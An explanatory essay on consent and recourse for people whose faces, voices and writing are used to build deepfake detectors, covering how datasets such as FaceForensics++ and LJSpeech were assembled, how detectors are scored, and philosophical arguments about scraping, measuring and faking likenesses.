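# Consent and recourse for people whose faces, voices or writing are used to build AI safety tools

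## How real people end up in the data behind safety tools

AI safety tools detect or block harmful AI output or abuse. They include deepfake detectors, voice-fraud detectors, and filters that catch abuse images or harmful text. Developers usually build them by training a model on examples, many of which are real people's faces, voices, posts and emails. Some of these people were paid to be recorded on a webcam and knew what the recording was for. Others put a video online or read a book aloud years earlier and may never have heard of the tool. Consent concerns whether they agreed to this use, and recourse concerns what they can do afterwards, such as finding out, objecting, or getting their material removed.

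### What a detection dataset contains

A deepfake is a fake image, video or voice recording made with a deep neural network. A deepfake detector estimates how likely a clip is to be fake. To train one, developers feed it clips they already know to be genuine or fake, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the network a little each time. These labelled clips make up a detection dataset. Its genuine samples, which speech researchers call "bona fide", are unaltered recordings of real people. Its derived samples are fakes made from such recordings, for instance by swapping a face or cloning a voice.

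Without genuine clips in the data, a detector could get a perfect score by labelling everything fake. Even with them, detectors can still lean towards calling clips fake. In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) ran GenConViT, a published detector, on test clips from the dataset its developers had trained it on. It correctly identified 98.2% of the fakes but only 56.7% of the genuine clips. At that rate, a newsroom relying on it would reject more than four in ten genuine videos, and nobody would know this without genuine clips to test on.

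Builders also have a reason to make the fakes from the genuine recordings instead of gathering them elsewhere. If all the genuine clips came from television studios and all the fakes from bedrooms, a network could score well just by telling the rooms apart. When a fake and its original share the room, the camera and most of the picture, the manipulation is the main difference left to learn.

The clips usually come with a record of who appears in them. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) describes an early release from Facebook with 66 actors. One file in the release lists, for each fake video, the person in the original footage, the person whose face was added, and whether the video is for training or testing. The target is the person whose recording the builders alter, and the donor is the person whose face or voice they put into it. The term "donor" comes from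 *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019); other teams use "source" or "swapped identity".

### One face and one voice

People who appeared in interviews, newscasts or video blogs on YouTube before 2019 may have ended up in *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019), still a standard training set for detectors of faked faces. The researchers collected videos with tags such as "newscaster", "interview" and "video blog" and downloaded those with a resolution of 480p or better. Software then found the largest face in each video and followed it from frame to frame. The researchers kept stretches of at least 280 frames and checked them by hand to exclude faces in profile or behind an obstruction, on which the faking methods failed. The final set had 1,000 clips, or 509,914 frames.

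Next they paired the clips by gender and by how much of the screen each face took up. One of their three faking methods trains a network on both people in a pair. The network has a single encoder, which reduces any face to a short code for things like expression, and two decoders, each of which can draw only one of the two people. To make a fake, the software encodes a frame of the target and runs the code through the donor's decoder. This produces the donor's face with the target's expression, which the software blends back into the frame, leaving the target's body, clothes and room unchanged. Another method, Face2Face, keeps the target's own face but makes it copy someone else's expressions.

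The three methods produced 3,000 fake videos. Rössler and colleagues used 720 of the original clips, with their fakes, for training, 140 for tuning and 140 for the final test. Their best detector labelled 99.4% of uncompressed test images and 85.5% of heavily compressed ones correctly. The 143 people who tried the same task, mostly computer science students, labelled 72% and 61% correctly.

The YouTuber's footage remained in use after 2019. The team also published the trained face-swapping models, because these let others "easily generate additional manipulations of these persons". In *RLDF*, Reddy and Das (2026) used the same videos to make fakes that change only one part of the face, such as the eyes or nose. They took 32 frames from each of 1,000 pairs of videos and applied eight swapping methods to eight facial regions, producing 2,048 new fake images per pair and just over two million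 in total.

It is unclear how many people appear in FaceForensics++. Rössler and colleagues refer to 1,000 identities. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) put a question mark in place of the number in their comparison table, explaining that FaceForensics++ is indexed by video rather than by person.

*The LJ Speech Dataset*, released by Ito and Johnson, contains about 24 hours of one woman reading from seven non-fiction books, split into 13,100 short clips with transcripts. She made the recordings for LibriVox, a project whose volunteers record public-domain books and give the recordings away. The recordings date from 2016 and 2017, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The dataset, usually written LJSpeech, became the default for training text-to-speech software to speak in a single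 voice.

Subramani, Ali and Malik (2026) then used her voice in *LJ-Spoof* to study the detection of cloned speech. They took about thirty families of text-to-speech systems, eleven of them already trained on her recordings, and varied the settings to get about 500 versions. In many of these systems, one model turns the text into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is over time, and a second model, the vocoder, turns the chart into sound. A newer kind of system needs only a few seconds of her speech as a reference.

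The result is about 2.8 million fake clips, more than 200 for every genuine one. In some, the cloned voice reads the same sentences she read, and in others it reads from 5,000 new texts that a language model wrote on subjects including politics. The team proposes training on equal numbers of genuine and fake clips to build a detector tuned to one particular voice.

Researchers also have to decide which recordings count as genuine. Some label a real recording fake once it has passed through a neural codec, which compresses speech and rebuilds it, because the output carries the codec's traces. Subramani and colleagues label it genuine because the words and the speaker haven't changed.

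### Three ways in

The YouTuber ended up in the data through scraping, in which researchers copy material in bulk from a public website without asking the people in it. The 59 celebrities in Celeb-DF were added the same way. Li and colleagues took 590 interview clips from YouTube and swapped the celebrities' faces to make 5,639 fakes, an average of ten real clips and about 95 fakes per celebrity. They say they chose celebrities because viewers know their faces and spot flaws more easily, and because celebrities are, "anecdotally", the main targets of deepfakes. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) extends the set to 22 faking methods.

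Faces have usually been collected by scraping. Barrington and colleagues list 14 earlier forensic datasets and mark ten as lacking consent and three as having it. They mark FaceForensics++ as partial, presumably because Google later contributed footage of paid actors to it.

The second route is recruitment. For the full DFDC dataset, Dolhansky and colleagues filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to appear in a machine-learning dataset and to have their faces manipulated. Barrington and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each of them $7 to answer 32 to 35 prompts on their own webcams. The first two answers supplied the speech for cloning their voices.

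A single fake can also combine people whose images were collected in different ways. According to the survey *Deepfake Detection* (2022), the makers of the DeeperForensics-1.0 dataset filmed faces in a laboratory and put them onto existing FaceForensics++ videos. The people they filmed had agreed to take part, but the people in the existing videos were strangers from YouTube. The makers still described everyone in the dataset as consenting.

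The third way people end up in the data is through reuse. Builders take genuine samples from a collection that someone else made earlier, often for another purpose. This is how the LibriVox reader was included, and the YouTuber the second time. It appears to be the normal route for voices.

In *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) audited 39 deepfake speech datasets and traced where the genuine speech came from. Builders mostly used established speech collections and seldom social media, and few datasets consisted entirely of new recordings. They most often used LJSpeech, the Mandarin collection AISHELL, and VCTK, which the University of Edinburgh recorded for a voice-cloning toolkit. LJSpeech comes from recordings by LibriVox volunteers, as do LibriSpeech, LibriTTS and Multilingual LibriSpeech, which builders also use.

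Staněk and colleagues say that "many" of the datasets overlap in this way, but they give no number because too many builders fail to disclose which speakers they used. An earlier survey, *A Comprehensive Survey with Critical Analysis for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Pham, Lam and colleagues, 2024), allows a rough count. It lists the origin of the genuine speech for 20 datasets, and about twelve of them reuse an existing collection.

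The real share is probably higher. Pham and colleagues credit the speech in ASVspoof 2019, a widely used benchmark, to volunteers. But the audit lists 46 male and 61 female speakers for that set and for three others, including STOPA, which Subramani and colleagues describe as based on VCTK. The four sets probably use recordings of the same people.

The rest of the audit's figures describe how little the documentation says about the speakers:

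| What the audit recorded | Datasets |
|---|---|
| No speaker count at all | 11 of 39 |
| Speaker counts for both women and men | 19 of 39 |
| One language only | 25 of 39 |
| No licence | 8 of 39 |
| Not publicly available | 6 of 39 |

Consent is missing from the table because Staněk and colleagues did not examine it. They asked whether anyone could test these detectors for fairness, and whether training on one dataset and testing on another means much when both contain the same voices. They did record licences, and 26 of the 33 public datasets have a permissive one. But a licence covers what a downloader may do with the files. It does not show what the speakers expected when they made the recordings, and carry-over brings together people who expected quite different things. VCTK speakers recorded for a voice-cloning toolkit, while LibriVox readers recorded for audiobook listeners.

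Reusing faces from one dataset in another also makes people hard to trace. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023) examined 125 image and video datasets built from public material and found that people mostly could not follow their own picture through them. Research teams pass faces on without telling the people pictured, and copies can stay in circulation after a dataset's makers have withdrawn the original.

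### Copying, measuring and faking

Whichever way a person gets in, builders may do three different things to them.

The first is copying. Someone downloads the recording, stores it and often passes it to other researchers. The recording itself doesn't change, but more people have it.

Measuring means computing numbers from a person's body, and some measurements are more specific to the person than others. The face detector that Rössler and colleagues used gives the position and size of a face but does not identify whose it is. Face2Face fits a three-dimensional model to the particular person. Barrington and colleagues needed lookalikes to make convincing swaps, so they ran five video frames of each participant through CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and averaged the output into one list of numbers per person. They then paired people whose numbers were close together, since those people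 tended to share gender, ethnicity and facial features. A voiceprint is the equivalent for speech, a numerical description of a voice that can be used to tell one speaker from another.

Faking, or making a derived sample, affects the target and the donor differently. A face swap replaces the target's face in their own video with the donor's, so the donor appears to be somewhere they never were. A cloned voice may need only a donor and a text, with no target.

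A builder can do one of these things without the others. In-the-Wild, a speech dataset with 58 speakers, was built by copying ready-made clips, without generating any fakes. Builders can also find lookalikes without measuring faces. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) matched its recruits by language, sex, age and ethnicity. With carry-over, separate teams may do the copying, measuring and faking years apart, as happened to the LibriVox reader.

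Red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it produce harmful output, can create a fake of a real person without the tester copying a photograph or measuring a face. For example, a tester might type a politician's name into an image generator, ask for a compromising picture, and get one.

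## Measuring what real people's data adds to a detector

Anyone who copies strangers' recordings into a detection dataset can defend it by saying that detectors need realistic data. This defence assumes that detectors trained on laboratory data fail on the fakes people actually meet, which plenty of evidence supports. It also assumes that recordings of people who never agreed would fix the failure, which hardly anyone has tested.

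### Scoring a detector

Researchers most often summarise a detector's performance with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine sample. Perfect sorting gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate genuine samples as more suspicious than fakes.

A working tool raises an alarm when a clip scores above a set threshold. AUC doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold, but the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate does. To calculate it, the tester sets the threshold so that, say, only 1% of genuine clips score above it, then measures the share of fakes that do.

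The two measures can give very different impressions. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports tests of twelve image detectors on 10,000 images from NTIRE, a 2026 benchmark. The best AUC was 0.62, which suggests a weak but perhaps usable detector, but at a 1% false alarm rate, no detector caught more than 3.8% of the fakes.

A detector's test results also depend on when the tester picks the threshold. In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested voice detectors on In-the-Wild, the set of ready-made celebrity clips. The F1 score, which combines how many fakes a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct, fell from 91.35% to 64.65% when they fixed thresholds beforehand instead of working one out from the test results, as anyone running a detector on new clips would have to do.

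### From laboratory fakes to fakes in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of the gap, though it is now largely out of date. The team gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used by journalists and later by the public. The team ran published detectors on this material and on the tests from the detectors' original papers. Average AUC on the 2024 material was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images.

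Some of that fall comes from how the clips were chosen, since people tended to send in the ones they couldn't judge themselves. The consent for the set is also weak, because uploaders accepted terms of use that allowed wide sharing, but the people in the clips had no part in that agreement.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of a single person speaking, and compared them with 271 genuine ones. These generators produce the whole scene, whereas older methods altered only a face. The nine detectors they tested were all trained on FaceForensics++, the 2019 set of YouTube videos. Their AUCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.943 on the face swaps and animated faces in Celeb-DF++, and from 0.440 to 0.697 on the new clips.

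| Detector | Medium | AUC on older test | AUC on newer test | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | Chandra and colleagues |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | Chandra and colleagues |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | Chandra and colleagues |
| DFD-FCG | Video | 0.943 | 0.498 | Shykula and colleagues |
| GenD-PE | Video | 0.899 | 0.697 | Shykula and colleagues |

The DF26 fakes never circulated, so they test detectors on new generators rather than on what people post. In *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026) collected verified fake audio from real incidents, such as scam advertisements, and found that detectors trained on the standard datasets did poorly on it. On SocialDF, a 2025 collection from social media, Schäfer and Steinebach measured an F1 score of only 50.89% with thresholds fixed beforehand.

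*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents between 2018 and September 2025, and some did well. The best academic detectors reached an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Four commercial tools scored above 0.94 on images, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 scored 0.97 on images and 0.85 on video. General-purpose models can look things up online, so some of their success may come from finding a fact-check of the same picture.

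Voice detectors can do better still. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports three errors in 4,524 files for Neural Defend's detectors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *DetectZoo* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.9987 for one detector on In-the-Wild, a dataset from 2022. So a detector can detect fakes from outside the laboratory, at least older ones. But a dataset builder can't tell from a ranking of finished products which training data made the difference.

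The detectors that did so badly on DF26 were all trained on footage scraped without consent. Such footage goes out of date like any other data, so whatever it adds to a detector may not last.

### Realism without new people

Much of the realism missing from training data depends on how a recording was transmitted, not on who is in it. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft study of fraud against telephone banks. A fraudster's cloned voice reaches the bank through a loudspeaker or a cable, then a handset, then the phone network, and each step distorts it. Most training sets contain only the clean file from the cloning software.

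The team cloned voices from two existing speech collections and sent the fakes through real phone calls, using two smartphones and an automated call centre. Only the test required new people. Its 80 participants role-played legitimate and fraudulent calls, using cloning tools of their choice. Adding the phone-call fakes to the training data generally improved detection on these staged calls more than adding a much larger batch of artificially processed speech. With both added, the team's preferred detector caught 88.2% of fakes fed directly into the call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, with a 1% false alarm rate.

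Shykula and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates the effect of the real people's clips from the effect of the generator even more clearly. They retrained one detector three times on the same 71 genuine clips, mostly of politicians and other public figures, and changed only the generator that made the fakes. Before retraining, the detector's average AUC on the other scenarios was 0.760. Fakes from HunyuanVideo raised it to 0.823, fakes from Wan barely changed it (0.766), and fakes from LTX lowered it to 0.723. The 0.100 gap between the best and worst results therefore came from the choice of generator.

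*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that, for speech, adding data bit by bit can never close the gap, because the differences between real and synthetic speech vary from one setting to another and keep changing. If that is right, neither scraping more people's voices nor recruiting more speakers will close it. The Microsoft results suggest that the right data can still help a good deal for a particular use, though perhaps not for long.

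### Faces of people who do not exist

A builder might also try to train a detector without real people's faces. In *A Dataless FaceSwap Detection Approach Using Synthetic Images*, Jain, Memon and Togelius (2022) generated portraits with StyleGAN3, a network that produces photorealistic faces of people who don't exist. They swapped each face with the next one in the batch and trained a detector to tell swapped portraits from unswapped ones. Because both kinds were synthetic, the main difference the detector could learn was the trace left by the swapping software.

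For comparison, they trained the same detector on real photographs from FFHQ, a collection scraped from the photo site Flickr. They also took the detector trained on synthetic faces and trained it further on 12,000 of the real photographs. The hardest test used celebrity photographs from a different collection. These are the accuracies when the same swapping software made the training and test fakes:

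| Training images | SimSwap fakes | SberSwap fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 74.4% | 93.4% |
| Synthetic faces only | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Synthetic faces, then 12,000 real photographs | 91.7% | 98.8% |

Detectors trained on synthetic faces were more accurate than those trained on real faces for one face-swapping program and less accurate for the other. Training on a mixture of real and synthetic faces worked better than using either alone. The mixture also narrowed the largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups, from 22 percentage points to 7 for SimSwap and from 11 to 2 for SberSwap, although the ethnicity labels were guesses made by software. The tests covered only still images and two known face-swapping programs, and included no fakes found in circulation.

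"Dataless" is also not quite accurate, because the method still depends indirectly on real people's faces. StyleGAN3 was trained on the same 70,000 Flickr photographs, and both face-swapping programs were trained on other collections of real faces.

*SYN-MAD 2022* (2022) describes a competition to detect face morphs, which are photographs blended to fool face recognition. The organisers allowed only synthetic faces for training, partly because consent for the use of real faces was often in doubt.

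Researchers, mostly in face recognition, disagree about how well synthetic faces protect the people whose images were used to train the generator. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) argues that synthetic datasets can train reliable recognition systems without compromising privacy. But Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, examined six such datasets and found that images from the generators' real training data had leaked into all of them. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used finished recognition systems to infer which of seven real datasets had trained the generator, and were correct in 54.5% of cases. This identifies a dataset rather than a person, but it shows that a system trained on synthetic faces can still be traced to real data. *Coincidental Generation* (2023) raises a different worry, that a synthetic portrait may happen to resemble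 a real person who was never in the training data.

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, make the broadest case against relying on synthetic faces. They argue first that such faces create false confidence, which they call "diversity-washing". Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset shows 100,000 different people, but its makers built them from 511 face scans, and only 30 of those scans were of Black men. The dataset would look diverse if someone counted the finished faces, even though every Black man in it was a variation on those 30 scans.

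Whitney and Norman also argue that synthetic data lets a builder sidestep consent. The generator's makers used real people's photographs, often without asking. Someone who then trains on the generator's output can truthfully say that the dataset contains no real people, and unless every step was documented, nobody can trace the synthetic data back to the people in the original photographs. They still see a use for synthetic data, for example when it is made from recordings of people who properly consented, or when the communities it depicts make it themselves.

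They were writing about face recognition, and the two arguments don't apply equally well to deepfake detection. A recognition system has to learn how people differ, so using 30 faces to represent a population is a serious flaw. A deepfake detector mainly has to learn the traces that faking software leaves, and the narrower gaps between ethnic groups in Jain and colleagues' results suggest that synthetic faces can sometimes make detectors fairer. The argument about consent applies fully, because the generator was trained on the same real people's faces whichever tool it is used to build.

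### What consented recordings can reveal

BabelFake, the five-language dataset recorded with 496 consenting participants, shows that builders can test detectors without scraping people's data. Segna and colleagues combined 11 video-faking methods with four voice-cloning systems and tested existing detectors on the resulting dataset. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.798.

The team controlled every combination of video and audio, so they could alter a person's mouth movements and either clone the voice or keep the original. With one lip-synchronisation method, LatentSync, the best detector's AUC was 0.823 when the voice was cloned and 0.493 when it was real. The detector is designed to detect a mismatch between sound and lips, but it apparently relied heavily on the fake voice. Fakes gathered from social media rarely come in the matched pairs needed for this comparison.

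Participants could also state their own sex and ethnicity. The same detector scored 0.811 on White participants and 0.747 on all others. Chandra and colleagues had to estimate ethnicity from appearance, which they did for a tenth of their visual material.

Everyone in BabelFake sits at home in front of a webcam, so the data suits a tool for catching impostors on video calls better than one for checking political clips. Detectors trained on BabelFake also classify nearly all of its test clips correctly, so a high score after such training would be weak evidence of how well a detector catches fakes from elsewhere.

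### The comparison that would settle it

A researcher could measure what unconsented recordings add by training the same detector design three times. The first version would train on consented recordings and fakes made from them, the second would add scraped data, and the third would instead add an equal amount of consented data. Without the third version, the researcher couldn't tell whether the second did better just because it had more examples. The fakes in all three training sets would need to come from the same generation of software. The researcher would then fix the detection threshold and test each version on fakes that began circulating after training ended, alongside genuine clips from the same platforms.

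Nobody appears to have published this comparison. A few experiments come close to it.

Chandra and colleagues retrained their detectors on 60% of the 2024 material and tested them on the other 40%. GenConViT's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and AASIST's from 0.43 to 0.91, while two of the three image detectors barely changed. These are large gains on real circulating fakes. The added data was unconsented, but it was also recent and came from the same sources as the test data. Consented recordings faked with 2024 software might have helped as much, but the team didn't train a detector on any.

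Segna and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison. They trained the same detector, (B)RAVEn, once on DeepSpeak, whose participants were paid and consenting, and once on MAVOS-DD, which they list as lacking consent. When tested on BabelFake using picture and sound together, the detector did slightly better after training on MAVOS-DD (AUC 0.739) than after DeepSpeak (0.721). Using sound alone, it did much worse after MAVOS-DD (0.439) than after DeepSpeak (0.601). The two training sets also differ in languages and faking methods, BabelFake's recording sessions were modelled on DeepSpeak's, and the test fakes came from a laboratory.

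One of the Microsoft team's results favours scraping. On In-the-Wild, Delgado and colleagues' preferred detector caught 72.0% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate after basic training. It caught 96.7% after they added speech from many public collections, along with versions of that speech processed to resemble fakes. One of those collections was VoxCeleb, a set of celebrity speech from YouTube. Others were telephone recordings, and the additions together roughly tripled the training audio, so we can't tell from these figures how much the celebrity speech contributed.

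The experiment could show that a builder can train a detector without data from people who didn't consent. But even a perfect version of the experiment would need to test the detector on fakes already in circulation, and the victims didn't agree to be in them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a test found that adding scraped data raised detection from 80% to 84% at a 1% false alarm rate. The tool would then catch 8,400 of every 10,000 fakes instead of 8,000. With or without the scraped data, it would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 genuine clips.

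A difference that small is hard to measure. If the test has 200 fakes and the two results are independent, chance alone could shift the gap by about 7.5 percentage points either way. With 1,000 fakes, the margin is about 3.4 points. The number of genuine clips matters just as much, because those clips set the threshold. DF26 has 271 of them, so a 1% false-alarm rate depends on two or three videos.

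## Deciding what is owed to people who were never asked

A builder can give three main reasons for using strangers' recordings without asking: the material was already public, a training file hurts nobody, and everyone gains from better detectors. Philosophers have answered all three, but mostly with medical records or fake pornography in mind, so their answers need some adapting. A reason that justifies copying a clip may not justify measuring the voice in it or generating new speech in that voice.

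### Material that was already public

The argument from publicity has two premises. The first is that someone put the recording where anyone could watch it, and the second is that anyone may use whatever the public may watch. If both are true, the builder doesn't need to ask permission.

The person who posts a picture or recording is often not the person in it, as when broadcasters post interviews or photographers post weddings. Scheuerman and colleagues imagine Jordan, an events photographer whose Flickr pictures end up in several datasets. Jordan chose to publish the pictures, but the wedding guests in them did not. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, point out that a Creative Commons licence releases copyright but doesn't provide consent from the person in the picture. People who upload their own clips have usually accepted a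 website's terms, but Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, doubts that this counts for much, since few users understand the terms and many can't realistically do without the service.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum challenges the second premise with her 2004 theory of contextual integrity. On this theory, information remains subject to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, give a medical example in which health professionals may properly share a patient's details for treatment, but the patient's employer should not receive them. To apply the theory, one compares the old and new flows of information by asking who sends it, who receives it, what it is about and on what terms it is shared. A new flow that breaks the old norms is suspect, though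 Nissenbaum accepts some that serve people better than the old flows did.

Copying a blogger's video changes who receives it and on what terms. The blogger expected strangers to watch, but could delete the video from YouTube and can't delete a laboratory's copy. Measuring the blogger's voice is further from what they expected, because ordinary viewers don't extract a voiceprint, and faking it is further still. LibriVox volunteers are a harder case because they gave their recordings away. Copying those recordings seems to break no norm, but someone reading a novel aloud in 2016 would hardly have expected voice cloning.

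Studies reviewed by Scheuerman and colleagues found that people's feelings about research on their online data depend on the kind of data, the purpose and who is collecting it. This suggests that people don't think "public" simply means "free to use".

### Files that nobody sees

Another defence is that the builder wrongs nobody, because an act wrongs someone only if it harms them, and a file that only a neural network reads harms nobody.

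The claim about the file applies to fewer datasets than it seems to, because builders pass detection datasets, and sometimes the trained face-swapping models, to other laboratories. Andrews and colleagues add that someone can combine harmless-looking data to predict sensitive things about a person. A builder who relies on this defence would have to keep the dataset secure and not share it.

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, rejects the claim that an act wrongs someone only if it harms them. A trespasser who damages nothing still wrongs the owner. Or suppose A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount. B gets only what A owed, but has still wronged A by acting in A's name. Philosophers call such cases bare wrongings.

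Carl Öhman imagines a man who makes a pornographic deepfake from a woman's public photographs, using software which guarantees that she never finds out and that nobody else can ever see it. Öhman thinks most people would still say the man does something wrong. But Kirkpatrick quotes two other philosophers, Story and Jenkins, who find it "not obvious" that a person who keeps such a fake entirely private does anything inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick concedes a stalemate and offers only to explain why it is wrong to people who already think it is.

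People have an interest in deciding how their face and voice are used, apart from their interest in not getting hurt. Kirkpatrick derives from this a right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of someone's physical features as raw material for performances they never gave. Face-swapping violates this right because it processes the person's own features into a new performance, unlike a hobbyist's painting of a celebrity from a photograph, which is the painter's interpretation by hand.

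This right doesn't cover copying a clip, because copying generates no performance. It is less clear whether the right covers measuring. Kirkpatrick claims that people have authority over their "biometric identity" in general, but the supporting argument is about performances, and a voiceprint used only to sort speakers isn't a performance. The right clearly covers faking, even when the purpose is detection. Kirkpatrick holds that a fake still wrongs the person if it is watermarked or kept secret, and a "fake" label in a dataset works much like a watermark.

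The cheque comparison is weaker for labelled training data. Kirkpatrick says that forging A's signature is wrong even if the bank spots it, but a forger is trying to act in A's name. If a bank printed a labelled imitation of A's signature in a manual for its clerks, it would be harder to say that the bank had usurped A's authority, because it wouldn't be trying to act in A's name. A might still object, and might be right to.

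### From sexual fakes to ordinary ones

Benn reaches a similar conclusion about pornography without relying on a general right over one's likeness. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Making a sexual image of someone requires that person's consent, separately from any consent to a sexual act.
2. An image is "of" someone if people can recognise them in it, or if it derives from a photograph of them. Benn calls the second link a material connection.
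3. Doctoring a photograph need not break either link. Victorian studios removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and the results were still portraits of their customers.
4. Adding sexual content to an ordinary photograph makes a sexual image of the person in it.
5. So anyone who makes a sexual deepfake without consent wrongs the person depicted.

No premise mentions a viewer. The maker commits the wrong by producing the image, whether or not anybody ever looks at it.

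The material connection matters for the target of a face swap, whose face doesn't appear in the result. Benn would still give the target a claim, because a headless or blurred photograph of someone is still a photograph of them. But she thinks the claim gets stronger the more the image resembles the person. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) describes a related wrong in pornography that fuses parts of different women into one pliable figure who can't consent to anything.

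The points about what makes an image "of" someone apply to nearly all of a detector's non-sexual fakes, and Benn notes that recordings in general have a material connection to what they record. But the demand for consent came from the sexual content. Benn thinks other uses can create the same demand and mentions advertisements, a picture illustrating a story on obesity, and fake political speeches, but she gives no general rule for identifying others.

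In each of her examples, someone seems to make the person stand for something they didn't choose, such as a product, a medical condition or an opinion. By that measure, a face swap that puts a donor into a stranger's video blog for ten seconds does little harm to either of them. The cloned LibriVox voice that reads new texts about politics in LJ-Spoof comes closer to what she describes. Nobody presents the words as the reader's own, so it isn't quite a fake political speech, but if a clip circulated outside the dataset without its label, listeners might think the words were the reader's.

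Benn's argument gives less support to complaints about copying and measuring. Copying makes no new kind of image, although she thinks moving a beach photograph onto a hard-core website requires consent, so a change of setting can be enough to support a complaint. Measuring a voice produces a voiceprint, which is only a list of numbers. Benn leaves open how weak a causal link can be before a person loses their claim, but suggests that using one pixel for a skin tone may be too little to support one.

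de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, doesn't treat all deepfakes as wrong in themselves. She asks whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether the fake deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A builder of detection data can answer two of these fairly easily. The intent is protective, and the files deceive nobody as long as their labels stay attached. That leaves the person's objection, which de Ruiter treats as the centre of the matter because face and voice are so closely tied to identity.

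De Ruiter would accept a fake made with the person's consent, "or at least without their known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval". This allows a builder more than Kirkpatrick does. A builder who keeps the content bland, as Segna and colleagues promised their BabelFake participants, has some reason to expect no objection. But the builder is still guessing about each stranger, and has an interest in guessing that they wouldn't object. Her test also concerns portrayals, so it offers little guidance on copying a clip or measuring a voice.

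### A small duty to help

Porsdam Mann and colleagues make the most developed case for skipping consent, though they make it for health records. They start from Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by could save by getting their clothes muddy. The duty of easy rescue, as they formulate it, is that a person ought to do something if it burdens them little and benefits someone else greatly. In the collective version, many people each take on a small burden and together produce a large benefit. For example, if people could end a blood shortage by each posting a few millilitres of blood, everyone should do so.

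The main risk of using people's health records without asking them is a leak. By one estimate from American figures, healthcare providers expose about 0.02% of people's records a year, or one in 5,000, and only some of those leaks do any harm. Asking for consent has drawbacks too, because the people who agree differ from those who don't, and this distorts the results. When the Hamburg Cancer Registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70%.

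The same argument for detectors would be that including one clip in a training set does a person almost no harm, while working detectors protect everybody. The argument is strongest on copying, because health records exist whether or not researchers use them, and the clip is already online. But Porsdam Mann and colleagues want sensitive records kept in secure facilities, or left at their source while researchers send queries to them, whereas teams pass detection datasets to one another with the faces visible.

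Porsdam Mann and colleagues drop the consent requirement for research on records that already exist. Measuring someone's face or voice creates something new, and the possible harm is hard to limit because, as Nishimura (2023) observes in *Human Subjects Protection in the Era of Deepfakes*, people can replace a credit card but not a face or a voice. The argument for existing records does not cover faking at all, because a derived sample is also new.

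Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, objects to the duty to take part in research as Porsdam Mann and colleagues word it, because it concerns benefits in general and not rescue. It would oblige a passer-by to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child happily bathing in a pond, if the toy cost little and delighted the child enough. A duty to prevent harm is more plausible, but much research doesn't prevent harm, and people have other ways to help. Ploug concludes that the duty to take part is an imperfect one, like the duty to give to charity, so people may choose whom they help and how.

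The conditions for a duty to rescue weaken the builder's case. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* lists four: a person must be part of the emergency, be able to help, have nobody better placed to do it, and not have to give up anything equally important. Few strangers on YouTube meet the third condition, because builders can recruit paid participants instead, as Barrington and colleagues did.

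A person's duty to give something also doesn't entitle anyone else to take it. Even if a man ought to give to charity, a fundraiser still needs his permission to take money from his wallet. Porsdam Mann and colleagues try to justify taking without permission by comparing their proposal to taxes, jury service and quarantine. But public bodies run all of these, and the proposal itself includes a research authority answerable to elected officials and publicly funded compensation for people harmed by a leak. A university team that downloads interviews has no such authority overseeing it and no such compensation to offer.

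### Famous people, large crowds and good purposes

Builders who pick celebrities because deepfakes often target them have some justification, since celebrities are among the people the detector should protect. Public figures also have to put up with a lot of unwanted attention, including satire. But that mostly helps to justify copying footage of their public appearances rather than faking them. None of the accounts of faking makes an exception for fame, and a convincing fake of a senator can do more damage outside the laboratory than one of an unknown blogger. The argument also doesn't cover people like the LibriVox reader.

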